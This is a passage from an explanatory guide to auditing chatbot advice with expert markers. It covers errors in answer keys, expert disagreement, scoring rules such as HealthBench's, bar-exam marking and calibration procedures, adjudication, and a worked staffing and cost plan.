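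Many audits don't allow enough time for checking. Krichevsky and colleagues say that the drug service's staff typically took between 30 minutes and two hours to write an answer. At half an hour each, checking 240 chatbot answers would take 120 hours of a specialist's time, and journalists have reported that checking a single answer can take hours. An auditor who pays for five minutes per answer will mostly get specialists' first impressions.

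### When experts really disagree

Some questions have no agreed answer, even among people who have read the same material. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for research on AI safety. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals from one to five. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

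Before the discussions, two researchers who had scored the same two proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 49% across all the revised judgements, and reached 68% only where a researcher reported strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a highly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often each proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimated experts' agreement at 77% by comparing the confident researcher's preference with scores from researchers outside that person's discussion. Sometimes the scores for the two proposals came from different people, which probably lowered the estimate a little. Agreement was 83% on the pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these.

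The 77% therefore describes clear cases that the researchers selected from a much less settled set. This makes sense for a test of models, because it would be unfair to mark a model down for missing a preference that experts don't share. But a sector audit that dropped every disputed question would make the field look more certain than it is, and could remove the questions on which users most need to hear that professionals disagree.

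Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, confusing text, unclear expectations about answering the prompt, or not knowing about earlier research, all of which better instructions and more time could reduce. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, which more careful reading won't settle. The participating researchers sometimes judged work outside their specialism, and Baig and colleagues recommend matching people to narrower areas in future.

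### Errors in expert answer keys

An answer key written by experts can be wrong too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked questions from MMLU, a popular test of language models that draws on exams and textbooks. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error. The errors included wrong answers in the key, unclear questions and questions with more than one right answer.

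Answer keys can be less reliable for harder questions. The research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test AI. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), it estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of those answers. The exam's reviewers did not have to fully verify the reasoning behind an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

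An expert's disagreement with a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of an error than it was a few years ago. Leading models now correctly answer more than 90% of the questions in GPQA's best-known subset, a higher score than human specialists have achieved. Giving ordinary advice is a different task, and a high GPQA score doesn't make a model right about ISAs. But when a capable model contradicts the answer key, the marker should look up the point before deducting marks.

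Bean and colleagues wrote their answer key more carefully. Three doctors revised each medical scenario until they all agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined the lists. A chatbot therefore gets credit for any condition that one competent doctor thought relevant, and doesn't lose marks for a reasonable minority view.

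### Matching markers to questions

The choice of marker should depend on what it takes to show that an answer is wrong and how much harm a missed error could do. The table gives a rule that an auditor can apply to each question before collecting answers. If a question fits several rows, it needs the markers from all of them.

| Kind of question | Who should mark it | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
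| One current official page settles it, such as the ISA limit | A trained non-specialist with an expert's checklist | Open the page, and pass any claim that isn't on the checklist to a specialist |
| It applies known rules to someone's circumstances, such as how to use an ISA allowance | A practitioner who handles that problem at work | Look up every rule and figure on which the advice depends |
| A mistake could cause serious or permanent harm, such as combining two drugs | Two practitioners in the exact sub-field, working separately | Consult sources for every answer, even when they agree |
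| Competent professionals give different advice, such as how much risk a saver should take | A panel of at least three, with different approaches | Agree on the range of acceptable answers before seeing the chatbots' |
| It asks whether people can understand and use the advice | People like the intended users | Say what they would do next, for a specialist to check |
| Nobody can verify the answer in the time available | No one, until a way to check it exists | Leave it out of the score and report how many such questions there were |

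Most questions about tax, law and health will fall into the second or third row. The first row covers fewer questions than it seems to, because a chatbot asked for the ISA limit may add advice about transfers or inheritance. The checklist marker can confirm the limit, but a specialist has to judge the added advice.

A panel can rely on its own knowledge to judge matters such as whether an explanation is complete enough. It must consult sources when its verdict depends on a number, date, dose or legal rule, when the rule may have changed, or when two members disagree about a fact. It must also consult them before failing an answer that contradicts the key. If no member has dealt with the problem recently, the auditor should find someone who has, because a person who doesn't know the field may look up the wrong rule.

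For each check, the panel should record the source, its date, the passage that settled the point and who read it. A link alone is not enough, because web pages change. If the source shows that the answer key was wrong, the panel should correct the key and re-mark every chatbot's answer to that question. If good sources conflict, the panel should record the point as disputed, accept any answer that a competent practitioner could defend, and publish the number of disputed questions next to the score.

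## Writing the marking guide and combining the marks

Markers can give an answer a single mark for overall quality, or mark it on several criteria and let the auditor combine the results. An overall mark is quick, and it lets an experienced adviser take account of things that are hard to list, such as whether the parts of a financial plan fit together. But two advisers can give an answer three out of five for different reasons, and the mark doesn't show what either thought was wrong. Marks on separate criteria show where an answer lost credit, so someone else can check them. A list of criteria takes much longer to write, though, and good content that isn't on it gets no marks.

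### Ranking answers or holding them to a standard

The auditor also has to decide what markers compare each answer with. For the older US bar essays, the NCBE trained markers to compare answers with each other. Gundersen (2016), who directed test operations there, describes sorting essays into six piles, from 1 for the weakest to 6 for the strongest. The best essays get a 6 even if none covers every issue. The NCBE chose six piles rather than five because markers tend to put too many essays in a middle pile.

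The NCBE can't try out essay questions on real candidates, who would remember them, so some exams turn out harder than others. Ranking solves this problem because a hard question, like a strict marker, lowers everyone's marks without changing their order. But the order doesn't show how good the whole group was, so the NCBE adjusts each state's essay marks to have the same average and spread as its candidates' multiple-choice scores, which it can compare from year to year.

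A sector audit usually has no second test for that purpose. If six chatbots all get the ISA limit wrong, a marker who ranks them will still give one of them a 6, and adding a worse chatbot would make the others look better. Ranking is enough to show which product is best, but an auditor who wants to say whether any of them is good enough needs a fixed standard.

The NextGen bar exam uses a fixed standard. According to Light and colleagues, each written question has a set scale and a definition of the knowledge and skills a candidate must show to reach each score. Every candidate could in principle get full marks. Under a fixed standard, markers shouldn't look for differences that aren't there. If all six chatbots explain the ISA limit correctly, all six should get the marks. This differs from Gundersen's advice to markers, which is to use the whole scale because a question on which everyone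 gets a 4 has no effect on the ranking.

### What a guide contains

For each written question on the NextGen exam, markers get the source material that candidates saw, the criteria for each score, notes that clarify the criteria, and benchmark answers. A benchmark answer is a sample answer with an agreed mark and a note explaining which criteria it meets and why it earned that mark. The samples show several ways to earn credit, so that markers don't expect every good answer to look the same. In an audit, the source material would be the official pages that settle the facts.

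Experts seldom write a good guide without seeing real answers. On the weekend after each of the older bar exams, markers met to grade a sample of candidates' essays and explain their marks to each other. The NCBE then refined the guide, sometimes changing how much each part of the question was worth, and sent out the final version a day or so later.

An auditor can do the same with a trial batch of answers. The batch should include some from every chatbot, with the names removed, or the guide may fit the habits of one product. After the trial, the auditor should finalize the guide. If the auditor later changes the guide for a question, every chatbot's answer to that question must be marked again.

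### Which criteria markers apply consistently

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how to word criteria. The study compared AI co-clinician, a Google system that talks to patients by video, with three primary care doctors, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a simpler version of the Google system. Ten trainee hospital doctors played the patients in 20 invented cases and marked each consultation as soon as it ended. For ten of the cases, a second trainee played the same patient with a doctor and all three AI systems and marked those consultations too, bringing the total to 120.

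The trainees filled in two forms. One had the same broad questions for every case, such as how clearly the doctor explained things, scored from 1 to 5. The other had items specific to each case, scored 0, 1 or 2. In a shoulder injury case, one item was whether the doctor guided the patient through a particular test of arm strength.

To see how well the results held up, Shah and colleagues checked whether both trainees put the doctors, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. They used a statistic called Kendall's tau-b, which looks at every pair of systems:

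tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs that both markers put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs that only the first marker scored as equal, and T₂ is the number that only the second did. The result is 1 if the orders match completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Three systems make three pairs, so if two markers disagree about one pair and there are no ties, the result is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

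| What the trainees marked | Form | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all the case's items | Case-specific | 0.915 |
| Checking for warning signs | Case-specific | 0.713 |
| Sending the patient to the right place for care | Case-specific | 0.545 |
| Asking about family history | Broad | 0.862 |
| Explaining clearly | Broad | 0.144 |
| Addressing the patient's concerns | Broad | −0.063 |

All the case-specific categories fell between 0.545 and 0.915. The broad form did badly on style and well on family history, where the marker only had to recall whether the doctor had asked about it. Whether a marker can observe the behaviour therefore seems to matter more than which form the question appears on.

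The comparison has weaknesses. The two trainees marked separate consultations, so a low figure could mean that the AI behaved differently the second time. The gaps between the systems also varied by measure. Average total scores on the case-specific items were 85% for the doctors, 69% for AI co-clinician and 35% for GPT-Realtime, which makes them easy to rank. On clear explanation, the doctors and AI co-clinician were only 12 points apart, so even excellent markers would have disagreed more often. The trainees also knew when they were talking to a human doctor, which could have led both to rank the doctors first.

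AI co-clinician trailed the doctors by 8 percentage points on the broad rating for management plans (82% against 90%), but by 20 points on the case-specific items about warning signs (67% against 87%). In a case about depression, for example, it did not properly check whether the patient was at risk of self-harm. Shah and colleagues note that a 1998 study of medical exams by Regehr and colleagues found broad ratings more reliable across cases than case-specific lists, but suggest that measures developed for students may miss serious failures by an AI, which can stay articulate while leaving out a vital question.

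Their rules for writing an item would suit most audits. A marker must be able to verify each item from the recording alone, a doctor's failure to do what it asks for must plausibly change the patient's care, and doctors with different styles must all be able to satisfy it. They also tested the items first and removed overlaps, so that a doctor would not lose marks twice for one mistake.

### Why doctors disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion

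HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a much larger collection of criteria for judging AI health advice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, most of which were generated by language models. A typical conversation has 11 criteria.

OpenAI also collected physicians' judgements of whether answers met 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Their agreement on the other 77.5% is less strong than it looks, because 77% of all the judgements were "yes", and two people who said "yes" at random that often would agree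 about 65% of the time.

Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when a conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. An auditor can therefore prevent some disputes by putting the saver's age or the patient's other medicines in the question, but not most of them, because these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The analysis also can't show how consistently physicians would apply the thousands of HealthBench criteria written for single conversations.

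Zheng and colleagues found a more specific cause in cases where two groups of physicians disagreed. An answer would give sensible general advice, but the criterion required something definite, such as the symptoms that should send the patient to hospital. Some physicians accepted the general advice and others did not. A note in the marking guide can settle in advance whether general advice is enough.

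### Letting good points make up for bad ones

Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule:

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points available

A result below zero counts as zero. In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling despite treatment. An answer earns ten points for telling the clinician in the first two sentences to call for help, seven for mentioning fluids and eight for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses ten if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The AI's answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, and a score of zero.

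This is a compensatory rule, because strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose the same guide had another 50 points for sound but less urgent advice, and the answer earned them all. The answer would then score 47 out of 75, or 63%, even though it still doesn't tell anyone to call for help.

ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical test, limits this. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, and an answer that meets fewer than ten gets nothing. If s is the number of criteria met, then:

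score = (s − 9) / 21, or zero if s is below 10

An answer that meets nine of the 30 criteria scores 0% under the threshold rule, instead of the 30% it would get from a simple average. One that meets 15 scores 29% instead of 50%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100% under both rules. For the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, the simple averages ran from 39.6% to 52.1%, and the scores under the threshold rule from 17.8% to 32.9%. The threshold rule made the models look much worse but did not change their order.

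The threshold came from physicians' answers to 285 of the cases. These answers met an average of 10.2 criteria, but the median was nine, so at least half of them would have scored zero. This may reflect the length of the list more than the physicians' ability, since few doctors would cover 30 points in reply to one question. The scores are also low partly because the researchers had removed cases on which three earlier models did well. The rule has no penalty for unsafe advice, so an answer could meet 20 criteria, recommend a dangerous dose and still score 52%.

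Lists this detailed take a long time to write. A physician spent eight to 16 hours writing each case and its criteria, and another physician spent two to four hours checking them.

### How the rule decides the headline

An all-pass rule is stricter than either of these, because an answer passes only if every required element is present and correct. Suppose a good answer needs ten elements, and a chatbot gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others. Its average mark is 92%, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. An auditor could truthfully report that the chatbot scored 92%, or that it failed on 57% of questions.

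The result also depends on how many elements the guide contains and whether the rule forgives a single mistake:

| Elements required | Average mark | Answers with every element right | Answers with at most one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 92% | 43% | 81% |
| 20 | 92% | 19% | 52% |

Real mistakes are rarely independent. A chatbot that misunderstands a question may get everything in its answer wrong, which concentrates its mistakes in a few answers. In the extreme case, 8% of answers would be entirely wrong and the other 92% would pass. If no answer contained more than one mistake, 80% of answers would contain one and only 20% would pass. The average mark is 92% in both cases, so readers need to see the pass rate as well.

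An all-pass rule makes sense when every element is essential, as with a drug's dose, its daily maximum and the medicines it must not be combined with. If the list also includes details that are helpful but not essential, the rule is unfair, because an answer can fail for omitting something a competent adviser might also leave out.

Auditors can create the same effects by accident within a single criterion. A criterion that requires "all of the following" is a small all-pass rule, while "at least one of the following" gives full credit for a single item on the list. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split such criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test based on clinicians' chats, into separate items that shared the points equally. They then had language models mark the same answers again. On the conversations affected, splitting the "at least one" criteria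 lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 19.

Over the whole test, the two effects partly cancelled out. The scores of six models fell by less than three points, and their order did not change. Dixit and Hosseini point out that the physicians may have intended the original wording. "At least one" is right when the options are alternatives, such as calling an ambulance or going straight to a hospital, and wrong when a good answer should include them all.

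### Dangerous errors, omissions and padding

A guide can also miss a serious error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of a set of AI answers to health questions, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. Clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, each made up of an original answer and its altered version, and in 80% of their reviews they said that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. When a language model marked both versions using the HealthBench criteria, the most common result was the same score for both. The original version scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error.

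Wrong doses were among the errors the criteria caught least often, though the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. A criterion works best when it names the fact that the answer got wrong. A human specialist is more likely than a model to notice a hundredfold overdose, but can't take marks off for it under the guide if no criterion covers doses.

One remedy is to record dangerous errors separately from the marks. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends that case writers list the hazards before they see any answers, including unacceptable actions and the omission of essential steps. A marker who finds a listed hazard flags the answer and records the words that triggered the flag, which a high total can't cancel. An unflagged answer may still contain dangerous errors that aren't on the list, so the guide also needs an open question about whether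 any other statement could cause serious harm, with instructions to quote it and check it against a source.

Software can help to find such statements, but it may raise many false alarms. Farrow and colleagues had a model break answers into separate claims and search for evidence on each. Among 380 pairs in which the original and altered answers had tied, this method flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were real mistakes. A specialist would have to check each flagged claim.

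Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, so the experts should write down what an answer must contain before they read any answers, and separate the essential points from the optional ones. Shah and colleagues, for example, distinguished "non-negotiable" safety steps from "flexible" matters such as the order of an explanation. If the question leaves out an essential fact, a chatbot should get credit for asking for it.

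Padding is a bigger problem with chatbots than with exam candidates. Olson's advice to treat each paper as an empty bucket suits a timed exam, where every extra sentence takes up the candidate's time. A chatbot can easily add ten general tips, and some will probably match something in the guide. In ClinConsensus, answers met 60% of the general criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 39% of those on the clinical details of the case. Longer answers scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.21 after adjusting for differences between models and cases.

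The best protection is to give most of the marks to content specific to the question and none to advice the user doesn't need. A criterion can also require the most important step to come first, as in the haemophilia example. To test the guide, an auditor can add true but useless paragraphs to a practice answer and see whether its mark goes up.

When an answer includes something correct and useful that nobody foresaw, the marker should note the passage without awarding points. The panel should then decide whether it helps the user as much as the content already in the guide. If it does, the panel adds it to the guide, which means re-marking that question. Letting each marker award a bonus would bring back the differences between markers that the guide is supposed to remove.

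### A short guide for the ISA question

This is what a guide might look like for "How should I invest my £25,000 ISA allowance this year?", for answers collected in Britain in the 2026–27 tax year. The points are illustrative, and practising advisers would need to agree on them. The limit comes from the UK government's page on ISAs.

| Criterion | Points | Note for markers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the annual ISA limit as £20,000 | 2 | Dividing up £20,000 without mentioning a limit doesn't count |
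| Tells the saver that £25,000 is too much for one tax year | 2 | Any clear wording counts |
| Suggests something to do with the other £5,000 | 2 | For example, an ordinary savings account, or an ISA from 6 April |
| Deals with when the saver will need the money | 2 | Either asking, or giving different plans for different dates, earns both points |
| Suggests keeping some cash for emergencies | 1 | The cash can be inside or outside an ISA |
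| Warns that investments can fall in value | 1 | A general disclaimer about financial advice doesn't count |

**Serious error.** The answer fails if it recommends paying more than £20,000 into ISAs in the tax year, however many points it earns. Paying in £20,000 now and £5,000 from 6 April is within the rules.

The marker quotes any other false statement and checks it against an official source. Two advisers then decide whether the error is serious enough to fail the answer. The marker checks any claim about future ISA limits against the latest government announcement.

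Markers give no points for content that isn't in the table. If it is correct and would help this saver, they send it to the panel.

The benchmark answers show markers how to apply these rules:

| Benchmark answer | Points | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the limit is £20,000, so £5,000 must wait until April. Suggests cash for emergencies and for money needed within five years, and a global fund for the rest, which could fall in value | 10 | No serious error | Meets every criterion in a few sentences |
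| Explains the limit and puts £5,000 in a savings account, then puts all £20,000 in a global fund | 6 | No serious error | The tax rules are right, but the plan ignores the saver's circumstances |
| Gives the £20,000 limit in the first line, then puts £10,000 in a cash ISA for emergencies and £15,000 in a fund, with a warning about risk | 4 | Fails | Stating the right limit doesn't cancel a plan that breaks it |
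| Gives the same £25,000 plan and warning without mentioning the limit | 2 | Fails | The sensible advice earns its two points but can't make up for the error |

Two markers without a guide could reasonably have given the last answer three out of five and zero, but with this guide both should give it two points and a fail. If a chatbot gave these four answers to four savers, its average mark would be 55%, and half of its answers would contain a serious error. The auditor should publish both figures.

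## Training markers and keeping their standard steady

Two advisers with the same marking guide may apply it differently. One might accept "a rainy-day fund" as cash for emergencies, while the other wants an amount. Either might also be stricter on Friday than on Monday. The NextGen bar exam tries to control these differences with checks that begin before marking and continue until the last answer is marked.

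### The NextGen procedure

Light and colleagues described the plan in 2024, and NCBE's *The NextGen UBE* (2026) sets out the version that the NCBE prepared for launch.

1. **Training.** Markers complete online modules and score practice answers. For their own question, they study benchmark answers, common mistakes and borderline cases.
2. **Calibration.** Before starting on a question, each marker scores five to ten answers that already have agreed marks. Nobody may mark real answers until they have met the required standard.
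3. **Random order.** The system removes candidates' names and shuffles the answers, so a marker's strict afternoon doesn't fall on one group of candidates.
4. **Two marks.** Two people score every answer, and neither can see the other's mark.
5. **Seeded answers.** The system slips in answers with known marks, and warns markers who start to depart from those marks.
6. **Live monitoring.** Supervisors watch how each marker's scores are spread and how often they conflict with a partner's. They can send a marker back to the guide or arrange a discussion.
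7. **Adjudication.** If two marks differ by more than a set tolerance, either the markers discuss the answer and agree on a mark, or a team leader decides. The system keeps the original marks as well as the final one.

The seeded answers are clear examples of each score. A marker who marks them correctly has remembered the standard but may still disagree with colleagues about borderline answers, so the exam needs the second mark too.

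The older bar exam relied more on discussion. Olson recommends that markers start with at least 30 real papers, stopping after every five or so to compare marks and resolve differences. In PACES, the clinical exam for future hospital specialists, the two examiners see the patient beforehand and agree what a competent candidate should find, then mark separately. PLAB 2 has only one examiner per station, so there is no second mark to reveal an unusually strict examiner.

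### What happened in the trials

In the field test of early 2024, 61 volunteers marked more than 37,000 answers by law students and recent graduates. The markers came from 28 jurisdictions according to Light and colleagues, or 27 according to NCBE's *NextGen Research Brief*. They spent an average of 13 hours and 43 minutes each, including time spent reading the guides. That is less than a minute and a half per answer, which was possible because many answers were short.

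Two people marked each of 11,127 answers, and 30% of those answers went to adjudication. The NCBE gives the double-marked share as 44%, although 11,127 is 30% of 37,000. The figures would roughly fit if 37,000 were the number of marks rather than answers, with double-marked answers counted twice.

The field test lacked several of the checks in the final procedure. Light and Shoemaker (2026), who work on scoring at the NCBE, report that it had no calibration and only a handful of seeded answers. They also report that drift, a gradual change in a marker's standard, was hard to detect.

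By the last full trial, in January 2026, the NCBE had added calibration, more seeded answers, live monitoring and a second mark for every answer. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Beta Test* (2026) describes 140 markers in 54 teams, who worked from 6 to 27 February. This table compares the share of answers that needed adjudication with the share in an earlier full-length trial:

| Type of task | October 2024 | January 2026 |
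|---|---|---|
| Drafting or editing a document | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Legal research, longer answer | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| Legal research, short answers | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Advising a client | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Performance tasks | 5.5% | 22.7% |
| All answers | 20.0% | 19.2% |

The adjudication rate fell for four types of task but roughly quadrupled for performance tasks. NCBE acknowledges this exception in its full report, but the extract in its magazine, The Bar Examiner (2026), omits it and describes adjudication rates as consistent with the earlier trial or modestly lower.

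The NCBE found that teams that met several times to discuss their marking had much lower adjudication rates than teams that never met or met only at the end. Regular meetings may help, but the teams that met often may also have been more careful in other ways. Light and Shoemaker add that the trial covered three times as much material as a normal exam, which meant simplifying the training.

Double marking revealed that one marker was not following the guide. On four client-advice questions, this person's marks agreed with a partner's only 47% to 56% of the time, compared with 78% for that type of task overall. If the marker had worked alone, the scores might have looked consistent.

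The markers were less satisfied with calibration than with the scoring guide. Of the 102 who answered a survey, 88.2% thought the guide was adequate, but 72.5% thought there was enough calibration during marking.

The first real sitting took place in July 2026. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) gives a total of 2,640 candidates. Hill's *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (2026) reports that Washington state had to abandon its July exam because of equipment problems, and that 171 people took a replacement on 3 September. The NCBE had said it would compare agreement and adjudication rates after launch with those from the trials. It does not appear to have published the new rates by early December, so the trials remain the best evidence on how well the procedure works.

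### How a marker's standard slips

Markers go wrong in several ways, and each leaves a different pattern in the data.

| Problem | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The marker is stricter or more lenient than the others throughout | Marks on seeded answers are off in the same direction from the start |
| Drift | The marker's standard gradually moves | Early seeded answers get the right mark, and later ones are increasingly too high or too low |
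| Fatigue | The marker reads less carefully | Marks become erratic late in a session and recover after a break |
| Influence of the previous answer | An average answer looks good after several poor ones | A second marker who read the answers in another order gives it a lower mark |
| Misreading the guide | The marker applies a criterion wrongly | Agreement is low on one question or criterion and normal on the others |

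An auditor needs both seeded answers and double marking to tell a shared shift in standard from one marker's mistake. If two partners become more lenient together, their marks will still agree, but their marks on the seeded answers will show the change. If one marker misreads a criterion that the seeded answers don't test, only comparison with the partner's marks will reveal it.

Albanese (2016), then the NCBE's director of testing and research, describes a different check, in which markers unknowingly receive papers they have already marked. This shows whether they mark consistently, but a marker who has been too strict from the start would pass. Albanese suggests a check after about every 20 new papers, but admits that nobody knows when drift starts.

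The influence of the previous answer could easily distort an audit, because markers often read several chatbots' answers to the same question in a row. If the chatbots always appear in the same order, the one that follows a weak chatbot gets an advantage on every question. Shuffling the order for each question and marker spreads this advantage across the chatbots. The auditor can measure the effect by comparing the two marks for each answer. If a marker tends to give a higher mark than their partner after reading a weak answer and a lower mark after reading a strong one, the previous answer is probably affecting the marks.

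### Settling two different marks

Suppose two experts mark each answer out of five, and the auditor allows a difference of one point. A third expert settles larger differences and decides cases where only one marker reports a serious error.

| Answer | First mark | Second mark | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | The difference is within the tolerance, so the auditor averages the marks | 3.5 |
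| B | 5 | 2 | The third expert gives it 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4, with a serious error | The third expert checks the source and confirms the error | Fails |

If the auditor had averaged the first two marks, answer B would have scored 3.5. Averaging all three would have given 3, which still gives weight to a mark that the third expert rejected. The auditor should choose a rule before marking starts. The third expert should mark the answer before seeing the other two marks, which could pull the new mark towards the middle.

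A tolerance can hide a consistent difference between markers. If one expert gives every answer a point more than the other, no answers go to adjudication and their agreement within the tolerance is 100%, yet their averages are 20 percentage points apart. The NCBE's agreement figures also count marks within the tolerance as agreeing. An auditor should therefore also report how often the marks were identical before adjudication.

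Discussion doesn't always settle a dispute, as Baig and colleagues found with AI safety proposals. When experts still disagree after checking the sources, the auditor should record the answer as disputed.

### The trap of checking only one side

Albanese cites a survey from April 2011, to which 41 US jurisdictions replied. Of the 24 that re-marked any papers, 23 did so only for candidates below the pass mark. Re-marking only these papers can correct undeserved fails, but it can't find undeserved passes, which are the mistakes a licensing exam most needs to prevent. According to Albanese, many bar examiners worry more about undeserved fails because they sympathise with the candidates and fear lawsuits.

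An auditor can make the same mistake by showing companies only the answers that failed and inviting them to object. The companies will point out the marks that were too harsh, and nobody will look for the errors the markers missed.

In this invented example, 60 of 300 answers contain a serious error, so the true error rate is 20%. The markers miss 15 of those errors and fail 12 sound answers.

| | Really sound | Really wrong | Total |
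|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sound | 228 | 15 | 243 |
| Marked wrong | 12 | 45 | 57 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

The first marking gives an error rate of 57/300, or 19%. If a second check is always right, the result depends on which answers the auditor sends for checking:

| Answers checked again | Errors in the final count | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 19% |
| Only those marked wrong | 45 | 15% |
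| Only those marked sound | 72 | 24% |
| All | 60 | 20% |

Checking only the answers marked as fails corrected 12 marking mistakes but made the measured error rate less accurate. After the first marking, the measured rate was one percentage point below the true rate, largely because the wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled out. Correcting only the wrong fails left it five points below.

The auditor can check a random third of the passes instead of all of them. Those 81 answers would contain about five missed errors, and multiplying by three gives an estimate of 15 among all the passes. With so few errors the estimate is rough, but it isn't biased.

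Markers who know that every paper has failed may also mark differently, out of sympathy or the opposite. After reading only poor papers, they may find the less poor ones impressive. Albanese recommends mixing in equal numbers of papers from above and below the pass mark, telling the markers about the mixture, and calibrating them again before they start.

The NCBE, however, prefers to put the effort into the first marking and not re-mark at all. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel reports that Colorado dropped its separate re-marking stage in 2013 so that markers would score everything while they were focused and calibrated.

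### A plan for six experts and 300 answers

Suppose an auditor has put 60 questions to five chatbots and has six experts who know the field well enough to mark any of the answers. Two experts mark each answer, so each expert has 100 to mark. Six people can form 15 pairs. If each pair takes four questions and marks all five chatbots' answers to them, everyone works with everyone else, and a marker whose standard differs from the others' will disagree with all five partners.

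The exam procedure needs to change so that experts calibrate on each type of question rather than on each question. A bar exam question can get thousands of answers, so ten calibration answers add little work. In the audit, each question has only five answers, and calibrating on every question would at least double the marking. The auditor can sort the questions into four types, such as applying a tax rule or correcting a false assumption, and calibrate on five answers of each type. The experts mark these 20 answers separately, discuss where their marks differ and write down what they decide.

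The auditor also prepares 15 seeded answers, one for each pair of markers, by taking them from a trial batch or editing real answers. Two experts who won't mark that question agree on the mark for each seeded answer. Each marker then marks five seeded answers, or about one for every 20 real ones. Markers are less likely to notice an extra answer to a question if they see the answers one at a time, without a running count.

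A marker who is off by more than one point on a seeded answer should discuss it with the auditor and re-read the answers they have marked since the previous seeded one, as Colorado's markers do. Five seeded answers will show a large change in a marker's standard but could easily fail to show a small one.

The table assumes that an answer takes 15 minutes to mark on average, since an expert who marks five answers to one question has to look up the rules only once. It also assumes that a fifth of the answers need adjudication, close to the rate in the NCBE's last two trials.

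| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guide and main sources | 6 experts × 2 hours | 12 |
| Calibrate | 6 experts × (20 answers × 15 minutes + 2 hours' discussion) | 42 |
| Agree marks for the seeded answers | 15 answers × 2 experts × 20 minutes | 10 |
| Mark every answer twice | 600 marks × 15 minutes | 150 |
| Mark the seeded answers | 30 marks × 15 minutes | 7.5 |
| Hold two meetings during marking | 6 experts × 2 hours | 12 |
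| Re-read answers after missed seeded ones | 60 answers × 5 minutes | 5 |
| Adjudicate | 60 answers × 20 minutes | 20 |
| Check a random sample of agreed marks | 30 answers × 15 minutes | 7.5 |
| **Total** | | **266** |

That is about 44 hours per expert. If each answer takes half an hour to mark, the total rises to 461 hours, so the auditor should time a few answers before agreeing on a budget. An expert who hasn't marked the answer checks the agreed marks for mistakes that both markers made. This check should include both passing and failing answers.

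If money is short, the auditor should first drop the second mark on half of the questions, which saves about 48 hours. Questions where a mistake could cause serious harm should keep both marks, as should a random sample of the others, so that the auditor can still measure agreement. Next, the auditor should test four chatbots instead of five, which saves about another 25 hours without reducing the number of questions.

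Calibration and seeded answers together take about 60 hours, less than a quarter of the original total, and should be cut last. Halving the time allowed for each answer would save almost 100 hours, but the experts would then have to mark from memory, and both could miss a fluently written mistake.

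## Hiding which answers came from a machine

A marker's belief about who wrote an answer can affect the mark, even after training and calibration. Exam bodies guard against this with blind marking. Albanese describes the usual method, which is to replace each candidate's name with a code so that markers can't act on an opinion they already hold of the candidate. The code also hides the candidate's reputation and anything the name suggests about gender or family background. If the exam body also hides earlier marks, a marker won't know how the candidate did on the previous question.

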